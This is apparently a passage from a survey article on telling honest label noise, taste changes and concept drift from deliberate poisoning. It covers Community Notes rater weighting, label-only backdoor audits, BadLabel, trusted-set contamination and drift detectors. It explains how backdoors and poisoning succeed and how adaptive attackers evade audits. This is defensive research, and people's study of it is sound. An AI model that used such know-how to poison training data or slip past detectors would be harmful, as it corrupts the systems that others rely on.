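But the comparison probably overstates the errors. The official definition uses the share of a school's pupils who qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, while Nemoto and Jain used the share of children in the whole school district who live in poverty. Families somewhat above the poverty line can also qualify for the lunches, and a school can be poorer than its district's average. A teacher could therefore apply the official definition correctly and still be counted as wrong.

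Nemoto and Jain's other test doesn't need true labels. They trained text classifiers to predict each label from the project's description. The average F1 score was 0.84 for grade level and 0.76 for subject, but 0.54 for poverty. They propose treating such a gap as a warning that a class is subjective. The gap could also arise because teachers write more about what they teach than about how poor their pupils are.

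If users do exaggerate, the usual noise filters will have trouble detecting it, because the false labels agree with one another. A classifier trained on them would learn the exaggeration as the norm and might flag the teachers who described their schools accurately, much as the gaslight trolls in SafetyMix made honest labels look suspicious. But these users are not poisoning data in the sense used here, because they want to influence donors, not a model.

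### How matrix factorization predicts a rating

To tell unusual taste from error, a recommender needs an estimate of each user's taste. *Matrix factorization* is a standard way to get one. It predicts the rating of item *i* by user *u* as

*r̂*ᵤᵢ = *μ* + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ + *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, *b*ᵤ describes how generous the user is, and *b*ᵢ describes how well people in general like the item. The last term measures how well the user and the item match. To compute it, the model takes two short lists of numbers, the vectors *p*ᵤ and *q*ᵢ, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the results.

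Suppose the average rating is 3.5, a user called Ana rates 0.3 above average, and a film gets 0.4 above average. Ana's vector is (1, −0.5) and the film's is (0.6, 0.2), so the match is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the predicted rating is 4.7. An equally generous user with the opposite vector, (−1, 0.5), has a match of −0.5 and a predicted rating of 3.7.

The entries in the vectors have no preset meaning. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them until its predictions come close to the known ratings. The first entry may end up tracking how violent a film is, or something that has no name. A penalty on large numbers keeps the model from fitting a few ratings too closely. This penalty works like a prior under which a new user has average generosity and no particular taste.

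The same idea can protect a model when the labels are opinions about text. Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, point out that malicious labels and honest subjective judgments can both look like statistical outliers. They used a dataset in which 82 people had labelled the emotions in about 58,000 Reddit texts. They simulated attackers who marked texts as negative if they contained certain keywords, such as "government" or "religion", and varied the share of attackers among the labellers from none to half.

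Two of the models learned something about each labeller, and a third ignored who had supplied the labels. The two personalised models predicted honest people's labels better than the third at every level of attack, and their advantage grew with the number of attackers. They didn't have to identify anyone as hostile, because a personalised model can learn that one labeller calls texts about religion negative, whether from malice or conviction, without predicting the same for everyone else.

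### When a user's taste changes

With fixed user terms, a change in taste produces a run of surprising ratings. Yehuda Koren's work on the Netflix ratings dealt with this by letting the user terms depend on the date *t*. For generosity, the formula is

*b*ᵤ(*t*) = *b*ᵤ + *a*ᵤ dev(*t*) + *b*ᵤ,ₜ

The function dev(*t*) measures how far the date is from the middle of the user's rating history, with a negative sign for earlier dates. The coefficient *a*ᵤ sets the direction and speed of a gradual change, and the last term applies only to a single day. If Ana gave an average of four stars at first and three stars some years later, a fixed term would settle near 3.5 and her recent ratings would all look too low. The gradual term accounts for this change. The model can let the taste vector vary in the same way, for instance when someone moves from horror films to documentaries.

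The daily term absorbs sudden changes in an account's ratings, which makes some attacks hard to detect. Suppose an account rates 20 films in one day, each three stars below the prediction. With a penalty that adds 5 to the number of ratings, the daily term is −60/25 = −2.4. Each rating is then only 0.6 stars below the new prediction, so a detector that flags unexpected ratings would probably miss them. If the account instead rates one film three stars too low and the other 19 as predicted, the daily term is −3/25 = −0.12, and the false rating is still almost three stars below the new prediction.

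The broad attack does less damage, however, because the model attributes most of the low ratings to how the user was rating that day and not to the films. This helps the recommender, but it doesn't help an investigator identify the attack, because a bad mood or a relative borrowing the account would produce the same pattern.

Many filters have no such term and treat any change in a user's ratings as a warning sign. Hawat and colleagues describe a group of filters that look at each user's history and count a sudden switch from always high ratings to low ones as noise. They warn that researchers often confuse *serendipity*, the discovery of something the user didn't expect to like, with noise. A filter in a live system also has to judge the first surprising ratings before later ones show whether the change lasts.

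Detectors of fake profiles have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe two statistics that many of them use. One is how closely a user's ratings match those of the most similar other users, which tends to be low for attackers. The other measures how far the user deviates from each item's average rating, with more weight on items that few people have rated:

RDMAᵤ = (1/*n*) Σ |*r*ᵤᵢ − *r̄*ᵢ| / *N*ᵢ

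Here *n* is the number of items the user has rated, *r̄*ᵢ is an item's average rating and *N*ᵢ is how many ratings it has. A disagreement of three stars adds 0.3 to the sum if the film has ten ratings, but only 0.003 if it has a thousand. Attackers tend to score high, but so would an honest fan of obscure films who disagrees with the other fans. A user who switches from blockbusters to silent films could also move from a normal profile to a suspicious one.

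GraphRfi, another detector in the survey, relies on the assumption that genuine users behave predictably. If someone's ratings differ too much from the predictions, the system estimates a higher probability of fraud and gives all their ratings less weight in training. This is gentler than removal, but an honest user whose taste has changed could keep looking unpredictable, because the model learns the new taste more slowly when the new ratings have less weight.

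Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, monitor items instead. False ratings that promote an item also shift its vector, and their method looks for these shifts without needing labelled examples of attacks. But honest ratings can also shift an item's vector, for example when a television series attracts a new kind of reader to an old novel.

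According to Zhang and colleagues, detectors that need labelled examples usually get them from simulated attacks. High accuracy on such data shows that a detector recognises the simulated attackers. Researchers would have to follow real users through a change in taste to find out how many of them the detector flags. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping precision high to avoid flagging genuine users.

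### Separating ideology from quality in Community Notes

A film site can make a different prediction for each user, but some systems have to make one decision for everybody. One is Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other support it.

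Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the standard model, which is a form of matrix factorization. It models the rating of note *j* by rater *i* as

*r*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *α*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *γ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ + noise

*μ* is the average rating, and *α* is the rater's generosity. The match term has one number for the rater's ideology, *γ*, and one for the note's, *δ*. X wants to know *β*, the note's quality after accounting for the other terms.

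Suppose ten people rate a note, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Eight of them are on one side of politics (*γ* = 1) and rate it 1, while the other two are on the opposite side (*γ* = −1) and rate it 0. The average is 0.8. If *μ* is 0.5 and everyone is equally generous, then *β* = 0 and *δ* = 0.5 fit all ten ratings exactly, so the note gets no credit for quality. If the two opponents had also rated it 1, the best fit would be *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0. (Both fits ignore the penalty on large numbers.)

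The standard model still gives every rater the same influence on *β*. Giving more weight to people who agree with the consensus, as confusion-matrix models do, can reward partisans, because when most people who rate a note share a political side, a partisan from that side can agree with them without reading it. Goyal and colleagues looked at a related idea, weighting raters by how well the model predicts their ratings. On the real data, these weights rose sharply with ideological extremity, because the ideology term predicts a committed partisan very well. A person who rates every note helpful is also easy to predict.

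Their solution is to replace *β*ⱼ with *ρ*ᵢ*β*ⱼ, where *ρ* measures how strongly a rater responds to quality. Let *d* be what remains of a rating after subtracting the average, the rater's generosity and the ideology term. Then

*ρ*ᵢ = (Σ *dβ* + *λ*) / (Σ *β*² + *λ*)

with both sums over all the notes the person has rated. If the result is negative, the model sets it to zero. The constant *λ*, about 2.18 with the paper's settings, acts as a prior that starts everyone at *ρ* = 1, or full influence.

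If someone rates every note helpful, and each note has a quality of either 0.4 or −0.4, the generosity term explains all their ratings, so *d* is zero each time. Their *ρ* is 2.18/2.82, or 0.77, after four notes and 0.25 after 40.

This starting point favours new accounts, including fake ones. The penalty also sets a new rater's ideology near zero, so the model treats the rater as politically neutral. Goyal and colleagues note that neutral raters affect the quality estimate most. They mention starting *ρ* at zero instead, so that raters have to earn their influence. That would make manipulation harder but probably slow decisions on new notes.

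An expert who spots a flaw that other raters miss loses influence at first. Goyal and colleagues expect the expert to regain it if later raters agree, which requires other raters to notice the flaw eventually.

### Fewer ratings and smaller shifts

The tests used about 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes by 412,381 people, from the six months before the US presidential election of November 2024. The new model left the typical rater's influence almost unchanged and cut that of the lowest 1% to less than half. The correlation between *ρ* and ideological intensity was only −0.075, so the model did not simply penalise strong views.

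Goyal and colleagues measured how quickly each model could estimate the quality of new notes. They froze the rater scores at a given date and, for notes that appeared over the next two days, compared each model's estimate from a limited number of ratings with its own estimate a few days later. The new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy the standard model reached with 20 to 160 ratings per note.

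A model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well on this test. The researchers therefore generated artificial ratings for notes whose true quality they had set themselves. When 10% of the raters ignored quality, the squared error fell from 0.128 with the standard model to 0.111 with the new one. At 50%, it fell from 0.324 to 0.204.

The first manipulation test replaced the real ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters. A third of these raters voted by ideology, a third voted at random, and a third always chose "helpful". Ranking people by *ρ* separated them from the remaining raters with an AUC between 0.951 and 0.975. The paper calls all three groups attackers, although the second and third behave like SafetyMix's lazy and safe trolls and could just as well be careless raters.

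The second test is closer to a real campaign. The researchers formed 100 groups of raters who shared an ideology and had each already made at least 50 real ratings. Each group rated good notes from the other side as unhelpful, targeting as many notes as it had members. The table gives the average squared shift in the target notes' quality scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Attackers per group | Standard model | With *ρ* | Reduction |
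|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

The new model limits such attacks but doesn't stop them. With groups of 80, the targets still moved by almost half a standard deviation (the square root of 0.226), compared with 0.57 under the standard model.

It helped least against the smallest groups, probably because their members gave few false ratings. In the simplified example, a person who has rated 100 notes accurately has a *ρ* of 1. If they then rate ten good notes as if these were equally bad, *ρ* falls only to 0.84, whereas 80 such ratings would lower it to 0.17. (This assumes that the false ratings don't change the notes' estimated quality.) Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group can also shift *β*, the standard against which the model measures every rater. This gives large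 groups another advantage, which may explain why the reduction is smaller at 80 than at 40. They also acknowledge that an attacker could build up a good record and then use it to give false ratings to a few targets.

### Whether rater quality lasts

Goyal and colleagues call quality sensitivity a stable trait. To test this, they split each person's ratings into two random halves, estimated the response to quality separately in each, and correlated the two estimates. The correlation was 0.41 across all raters with at least 20 ratings. It rose from 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings to 0.89 for those with 500 or more.

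These figures show that raters really differ and that the model can measure the differences if it has enough ratings. They don't show that a rater's quality stays the same over time, because each random half contains ratings from the whole six months. Someone who rated carefully until July and carelessly from August would score about 0.5 in both halves and look stable. Comparing the first three months with the last three would be a better test of stability.

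The test on new notes offers some indirect evidence, since rater scores from before a given date improved the estimates over the following days. But a few days is too short to show much drift, and an average gain over many raters could hide a minority who changed.

The formula for *ρ* also has no forgetting rate, so it ignores the order of the ratings. In the simplified example, someone who ignores quality on 100 notes and then judges the next 100 perfectly gets a *ρ* of 0.53. Someone who does the same in the opposite order gets the same *ρ*, although the first person's next rating deserves much more trust. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving older ratings less weight in future versions, so that people who improve can regain their influence.

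## Auditing labels for attacks that look like ordinary mistakes

Reliability estimates only work if the operator knows who supplied each label. Some training sets don't record this, and in others a single contractor supplied every label. In both cases, the operator can only check whether each label fits its input.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested such checks on *label-only backdoors*. Researchers showed in 2023 that an attacker can plant these backdoors by changing labels alone. The images are unchanged, so an auditor finds only some wrong labels, which careless labelling also produces.

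The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The attacker changed 1,500 labels, or 3%. In one attack, the attacker mostly relabelled trucks as deer, and in another, mostly dogs as cats. With no defence, the model trained on the truck–deer labels classified 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.5%, about three points below that of a model trained on correct labels.

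### Loss, margin and neighbours

The easiest signal to compute is the *training loss*. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the recorded label. If a photograph is labelled "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 2%, the loss is 3.9 and the label looks suspicious.

The *margin* is the model's score for the label on file minus its highest score for any other label. Networks usually learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so auditors can average the margin over training. For example, a dog mislabelled as a cat might have margins of −3, −2, 1 and 4 at four points in training, while a correctly labelled cat has 2, 4, 5 and 5. Their final margins are close, but their averages are 0 and 4.

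Neighbour checks compare images with each other. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, so that similar images get similar lists. The auditor finds the *k* images whose features are most similar and computes

*d* = (neighbours with a different label) / *k*

With *k* at 20, as in this study, a dog labelled "cat" scores 0.85 if 17 of its neighbours have the label "dog" and three have the label "cat". A variant compares the image with the average features of each class. It subtracts the image's similarity to its labelled class from its similarity to the best-matching other class. Wrong labels distort these averages, so Dey and Islam also tried a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of images in each class farthest from the average and then recomputes it.

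Dey and Islam tested whether an audit helps by removing the suspicious records, training a new model and measuring how often the trigger still worked. Researchers can use this test to find out which audits work, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to check whether a particular dataset is now safe.

### Which signals worked

The table gives results for two of the four attacks. The precision figures follow from the study's counts of flagged images.

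| Audit | Truck–deer recall | Truck–deer precision | Dog–cat recall | Dog–cat precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, cutoff set for 90% recall | 90% | 9% | 90% | 4% |
| Neighbours, more than half disagree | 91% | 46% | 68% | 37% |
| Class averages, automatic cutoff | 88% | 94% | 71% | 65% |
| Trimmed class averages, cutoff set for 90% recall | 90% | 95% | 90% | 39% |

An operator could use only the two middle rows, because setting a cutoff for 90% recall requires knowing which labels are false. The margin did about as well as the loss. Dey and Islam appear to have taken the margin from the finished model, so their result doesn't show how well a margin averaged over training would do.

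The loss did badly because the model had trained on the labels it was supposed to check. The neighbour check has the same problem if its features come from that model, since training moves the features of mislabelled dogs closer to those of cats. Its AUC on the dog–cat attack was 0.546 with those features, barely better than guessing, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels. The gaslight trolls in SafetyMix went undetected for much the same reason, because the classifier that checked them had learned from other trolls.

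Dey and Islam used the trimmed class averages to remove 2,981 images from the truck–deer data, which cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and brought accuracy back up to 92.2%. SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the features of the poisoned model, had to delete 10,000 images to get a similar result. On the dog–cat data, Dey and Islam's method removed 2,728 images and cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 24%. Even a model trained on correct labels mistakes 6% of dog images containing the trigger for cats.

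A higher detection score did not guarantee a safer model. Confident Learning, a standard tool that uses cross-validated predictions to find label errors, had a slightly higher AUC on the dog–cat data than the trimmed audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method removed the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 26% after the trimmed audit. The two measures can differ because AUC depends on the whole ranking, while an operator deletes only the records at the top.

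The audits did worst where an honest person might also make a mistake. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs for which at least half of the nearest neighbours were cats, but no trucks that close to deer. In all three attacks on pairs with some overlap, about a quarter of the attack survived. They tested only one attack on a pair with no overlap, truck–deer. The audits also did much worse when the attacker knew which audit the defender was using. Against such an attacker on the dog–cat data, the class-average audit found only 1.4% of the false labels and the neighbour audit found 58.5%.

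The study included no ordinary label noise, so it didn't test whether an audit can tell an attack from a mistake. By a rough calculation, if 5% of the labels were honest errors and the neighbour rule caught them as often as it caught the truck–deer attack, it would flag about 2,300 of them in addition to the 2,981 images it already flags. About 69% of the flagged images would then have wrong labels, which is useful for cleaning the data, but only 26% would be poisoned.

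The images and their correct labels never changed during the study. If honest users changed their habits, a neighbour check would flag their new votes until the new votes outnumbered the old ones on similar messages.

### Random flips and human errors

Researchers usually simulate honest mistakes by flipping labels at random. This makes detectors look better than they are, because a random label often has nothing to do with the input. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, built more realistic tests from the mistakes of real annotators. For one of their datasets, TweetNLP, both experts and crowdworkers had labelled each word in a set of tweets as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Chong and colleagues replaced some of the expert labels with conflicting labels from crowdworkers.

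The random flips produced high losses that stood out. The losses on human errors overlapped much more with those on correct labels, because people make mistakes for reasons present in the text. If a word looks like a noun in a certain kind of sentence, many people will label it as one, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. In one version of the data, the crowd's majority label was wrong for about 20% of the words. A model trained on that version agreed with the crowd's labels 89.3% of the time and with the experts' labels only 82.0%.

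Chong and colleagues then ranked labels by the loss of pretrained language models and checked as many labels as there were errors. At that cutoff, precision and recall are equal.

| TweetNLP errors | Share of labels wrong | Language models | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from individual dissenting workers | 5% | 66% | 36% |
| Mistaken majority votes | 20% | 48% | 44% |

Checking words at random would find 5% of the errors in the first case and 20% in the second, so the language models had a much smaller advantage over guessing when most of the crowd had made the same mistake. They did well on real errors in IMDB film reviews, where 69% of the labels they ranked most suspicious were wrong, compared with 41% for Confident Learning.

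A detector tested on randomly flipped labels may seem to separate mistakes from attacks when it only separates absurd labels from plausible ones, and honest mistakes are often plausible too.

### Errors chosen to do damage

Methods that tolerate ordinary label noise can fail when someone chooses the errors. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) describes wrong labels selected to do as much damage as possible. The paper calls them a type of label noise, although they are a form of poisoning. It tests 11 existing methods for learning from noisy labels, including DivideMix and ProMix, and a modified DivideMix that it introduces. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong.

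| Method | Random flips | Errors that depend on the image | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| ProMix | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

DivideMix keeps the labels with low loss and discards the rest, using only the images from those records. This works when labels are flipped at random because the network learns the correct labels first. BadLabel's errors form clusters far from the boundaries between classes, and the network learns those clusters before it learns the correct labels. After a few rounds of training, the wrong labels have lower losses than the correct ones, so sorting by loss tends to select the mislabelled records. Later in training, correct and wrong labels become almost indistinguishable by loss.

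The robust version adds a test early in training that shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The losses of wrong labels rise more than those of correct ones, which makes it possible to tell them apart again, though not in every case. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the robust version reached only 46.6% accuracy with 40% BadLabel errors, compared with 58.6% for an older method called RoG.

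An attacker would rarely control 40% of a site's labels. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ProMix still reached 95.0% accuracy under BadLabel, compared with 97.4% under random flips. But Zhang and colleagues measured only overall accuracy. The 3% attack that Dey and Islam studied barely affects overall accuracy, yet it gives the attacker almost complete control over how the model classifies images with the trigger.

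### How pure a trusted set has to be

Auditors usually compare doubtful records with a trusted set. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a few bad records get into that set. When they gave a leading detector of altered images 100 trusted images, it caught 99.95% of the poisoned ones. When they replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned image, it caught 3.11%, whereas random guessing would catch 50%.

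Some methods are less fragile when the trusted set contains errors. MW-Net uses a trusted set to weight each training record. With 20% of the training labels flipped at random, it reached 91.2% accuracy using a trusted set of 100 correctly labelled images. When 20 of those 100 were mislabelled, accuracy fell to 81.8%, still above the 70.0% from ordinary training.

Paying people to check the trusted set helps, but they miss some poisoned records. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional inspectors to examine sets of 1,000 images, each with 100 poisoned images. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when only the labels were wrong and about 89% when the attacker had changed both image and label. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. The inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images when the attacker had altered the images but left the labels correct.

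At the error rates for attacks that change both image and label, an inspector would accept about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones out of 1,000. If an operator then drew 100 trusted images from those accepted, the chance of including at least one poisoned image would be about 73%. If only 1% of the original images were poisoned, that chance would be about 11%, which is still risky if one poisoned image can disable the detector.

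The people who check labels may also be careless. Chong and colleagues found that some of the crowdworkers hired to verify suspected label errors spent implausibly little time on the text. With stricter controls, the number of labels judged correct in the same 1,000 Amazon reviews rose from 268 to 490.

Selecting a trusted set automatically is also risky. One method that Zeng and colleagues tested avoids images with unusually low losses early in training. Poisoned images have such losses in many backdoor attacks, but not in simple label flips. When they flipped labels in one class, most of the low-loss images that the method avoided were clean. Only 69% of the images it selected from that class were clean, compared with 83% for a random selection.

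Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. This assumes that poisoned records are a minority and follow different patterns from clean ones. In tests against a wide range of attacks, the images it selected as trusted were all clean.

### Using known attacks as examples

An investigation usually turns up some confirmed attacks as well as clean records. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use both. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the trusted set has only 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten categories and two known to be poisoned. The method works as follows:

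1. Train a network on a separate dataset to place images of the same category close together.
2. Compare each unchecked image with the 22 verified ones, giving each verified image a weight of exp(*τ* × similarity). The constant *τ* controls how strongly the closest matches count.
3. Divide the weight of the poisoned examples by the total weight, and remove the image if the result is at least 0.5.

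Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples, 0.6 to two of the clean ones and 0.2 to the other 18. With *τ* at 10, its score is about 0.95, even though the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones by ten to one.

When an attacker poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images to change how the model classified one particular image, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average. It removed less than 2% of the training data, but 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

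The clean examples had to cover all the categories. When Han and colleagues chose them at random from the whole dataset, SAGE removed roughly ten times as many clean images. A mail provider would have the same problem if its verified messages included no newsletters.

These attacks altered the images and kept their labels correct, so the results don't apply to label-only backdoors. SAGE compares images without using their labels, so a truck would get the same score whether it was labeled "truck" or "deer". Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if one of the 20 supposedly clean examples is poisoned. The method assumes that the remaining poisoned images resemble those already found, and an attacker could try to break this assumption by varying the images.

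### When a backdoor is also a natural feature

All of these methods assume something about how poisoned records differ from honest ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that such assumptions are unavoidable. A backdoor teaches the model to associate a feature of the input with a label, as ordinary training does, so an auditor who knows nothing about what the clean data should look like cannot tell a backdoor from a legitimate feature.

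In one demonstration, researchers added hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing any labels. A model trained on these images tended to classify other things in hats as cats. Training on a real collection that happened to contain many cats in hats could have the same effect without any attacker.

Some datasets contain such shortcuts even though nobody planted them, and an attacker can use them just as well as planted ones. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the photograph shows, and adding antlers makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) proposes that some false alarms from backdoor detectors may reflect natural weaknesses of this kind.

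A later theorem supports the argument. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector can work against every backdoor without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take only very few different values. Detection can still work in specific cases, and Khaddaj and colleagues set out the assumptions that make it possible:

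| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records form separate groups in a model's features | The attacker makes the two groups overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a known shape | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records don't help the model classify clean ones | The poisoned records have correct labels |
| The model can do well using only features that appear in more records than the attacker can alter | Important features are rare |
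| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | Another feature is stronger |

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer the last assumption because a backdoor has to affect the model strongly in order to work. They define the strength of a feature as

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

where *g*(*k*) measures how well a model does on examples with the feature when its training data include *k* others like them. If a few photographs with a red square are enough to make the model associate red squares with "dog", the feature is strong. Grass is weak, because one more photograph with grass in it changes little.

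To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment on random parts of CIFAR-10. They then removed the images that seemed to carry the strongest feature and trained a new model. Across eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two to three points. The method usually removed 10% of the data, so in the experiments where only 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images must have been clean.

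The assumption can fail even when an attack works well. In an experiment with 5% poisoned images, half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding more had no effect, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The trigger stood out only after the researchers trained on smaller parts of the data.

If an honest feature is stronger than the trigger, the method will remove honest records instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, since an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger. In a mail service, the strongest feature might be the layout of a popular ticket seller's booking confirmations, which thousands of customers have marked "not spam". A spammer could copy the layout, so the operator has good reason to stop the filter from relying on it, but no reason to suspect the customers.

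## Telling real drift from drift made by an attacker in data streams

A mail filter learns from a *data stream*, in which new records keep arriving, unlike the fixed datasets used in the label audits. Sometimes many users change their behavior at once, as when the ticket buyers all started rescuing their booking confirmations. A *drift detector* monitors the whole stream, whereas the Galaxy Zoo method tracked each volunteer separately. When the detector finds a change, it raises an alarm, usually so that the system can retrain its model on recent data. An attacker who can imitate such a change may get the model retrained on false records.

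### How a drift detector works

Many detectors monitor the model's errors. One of the best known, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) of 2006, looks at how far apart the errors are. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe its rule, which works roughly like this:

1. When a record arrives, the model predicts its label. If the prediction differs from the label on file, that counts as an error.
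2. After each error, EDDM updates the mean *p* and the standard deviation *s* of the gaps between errors, measured in records.
3. It divides *p* + 2*s* by the highest value that this sum has reached so far.
4. If the result is below 0.95, EDDM gives a warning and the system starts storing records. If it is below 0.90, EDDM signals drift, and the system trains a new model on the stored and later records.

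Suppose a spam filter disagrees with its users' votes on a random 5% of messages. The gaps between disagreements then average 20 messages with a standard deviation of about 19.5, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 59. EDDM raises an alarm when this sum falls below 53, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 5.5%. Six extra wrong votes per 1,000 messages, if sustained, would eventually trigger the alarm, whether they came from an attacker or from honest users. Because the margin is so narrow, chance can also trigger it. Khan and Sadaoui describe EDDM as sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms.

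Retraining after a drift alarm can do more damage than the alarm itself. Discarding old data lets the model follow changes in how honest users vote, but it can also increase the attacker's share of the data. Suppose a filter has learned from 100,000 votes, of which 250, or 0.25%, are false. If an alarm makes the system discard the old votes and retrain on the latest 1,000, and these include all 250 false ones, the false share rises to 25%.

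Other detectors ignore the labels and compare recent inputs with older ones. They can detect a new kind of email, but not a change in how people vote on the same emails. They also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five of them on the Adult Income census data in simulated 30-day monitoring periods. One popular measure, the population stability index, often gave false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 records. Correcting for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used detection schemes miss some patterns of drift.

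Even a detector that caught every change would not show who caused it. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) points out that drifts with quite different causes can look identical in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

### Corrupted records and false concepts

Researchers use "adversarial drift" for two different things. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), it means that attackers change their behaviour to get past a deployed classifier, as when spammers reword their messages. The model should adapt to this drift, because the reworded messages are still spam. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020; journal version 2023), Korycki and Krawczyk use the term for false changes that an attacker introduces by poisoning the stream. The model should not adapt to these changes. They divide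 these poisoning attacks into two kinds.

In an *instance-based* attack, the attacker scatters individual records with flipped labels or altered features through the stream. Korycki and Krawczyk expect such records to slow or distort the model's adaptation to a real change, but not to cause a false alarm. With a detector as sensitive as EDDM, the records could probably cause false alarms too.

In a *concept-based* attack, the false records form a consistent pattern. A spammer might use many accounts to vote "not spam" on every pharmacy advertisement with a certain layout. Because the records agree with one another, a filter for outliers is unlikely to catch them, and the model may adapt to the false pattern as if it were a real change. The attacker can also use a false pattern to hide a real change. If subscribers start marking a newsletter as spam, its sender can use other accounts to keep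 voting "not spam", so that the old pattern still seems valid.

Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while attacks come and go and make up only a small share of the records. This is reasonable if the attacker has few accounts. But honest changes also start small, and some come and go with the seasons. The first ticket buyers to rescue their confirmations would look like attackers until enough others did the same. An attacker could also make an attack look like real drift by continuing to add accounts.

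### A detector that learns what normal data look like

The detector uses a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its training data. One layer represents a record's features and another its label. A hidden layer connected to both summarises the record, and the network rebuilds the features and label from that summary. It should rebuild familiar kinds of records well and unfamiliar ones badly.

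The score for a record is its reconstruction error:

*R* = √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ)² + Σ(*y*ₖ − *ỹ*ₖ)² )

Here the *x*ᵢ are the record's features, *y*ₖ is 1 if *k* is the recorded label and 0 otherwise, and a tilde marks the network's reconstruction.

Suppose an email contains a link (1), doesn't come from a known sender (0) and has the label "spam" (1, 0). If the network reconstructs these values as 0.9, 0.2 and (0.8, 0.2), the error is √0.13, or 0.36. If a user had voted "not spam" and the reconstruction stayed the same, the error would be 1.15.

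The detector then works on small batches, which had 25 to 100 records in the tests:

1. Average the reconstruction error over each batch.
2. Fit a straight line to the averages of recent batches. Its slope shows whether the error is rising.
3. Test whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one, using a standard statistical test called Granger causality. If it does, the detector assumes there is no drift. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

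If a fifth of the emails in a batch have an unexpected "not spam" vote like the one above, the average error rises from 0.36 to 0.52. The rise is the same whether the votes come from spammers or ticket buyers.

The network keeps training on the stream, so poisoned records could gradually change what it treats as normal. Korycki and Krawczyk add two safeguards. One limits the influence of extreme records on training. Normally, each weight *w* changes according to how often a feature and a hidden unit are active together in the data, compared with the network's own reconstructions. The robust version reduces the part that comes from the data:

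*w* ← *w* − *η*(*E*ᵣₑ꜀ₒₙ − *θE*_data)

The two *E* terms are those averages, *η* is the learning rate, and *θ* is a factor whose estimate gives little weight to records with extreme losses.

The other safeguard adds a gate to each feature and a model of what corrupted values look like. If a value fits the corruption model, the gate closes and the network doesn't learn from that value. This is meant to handle whole groups of false records, which may not look extreme individually.

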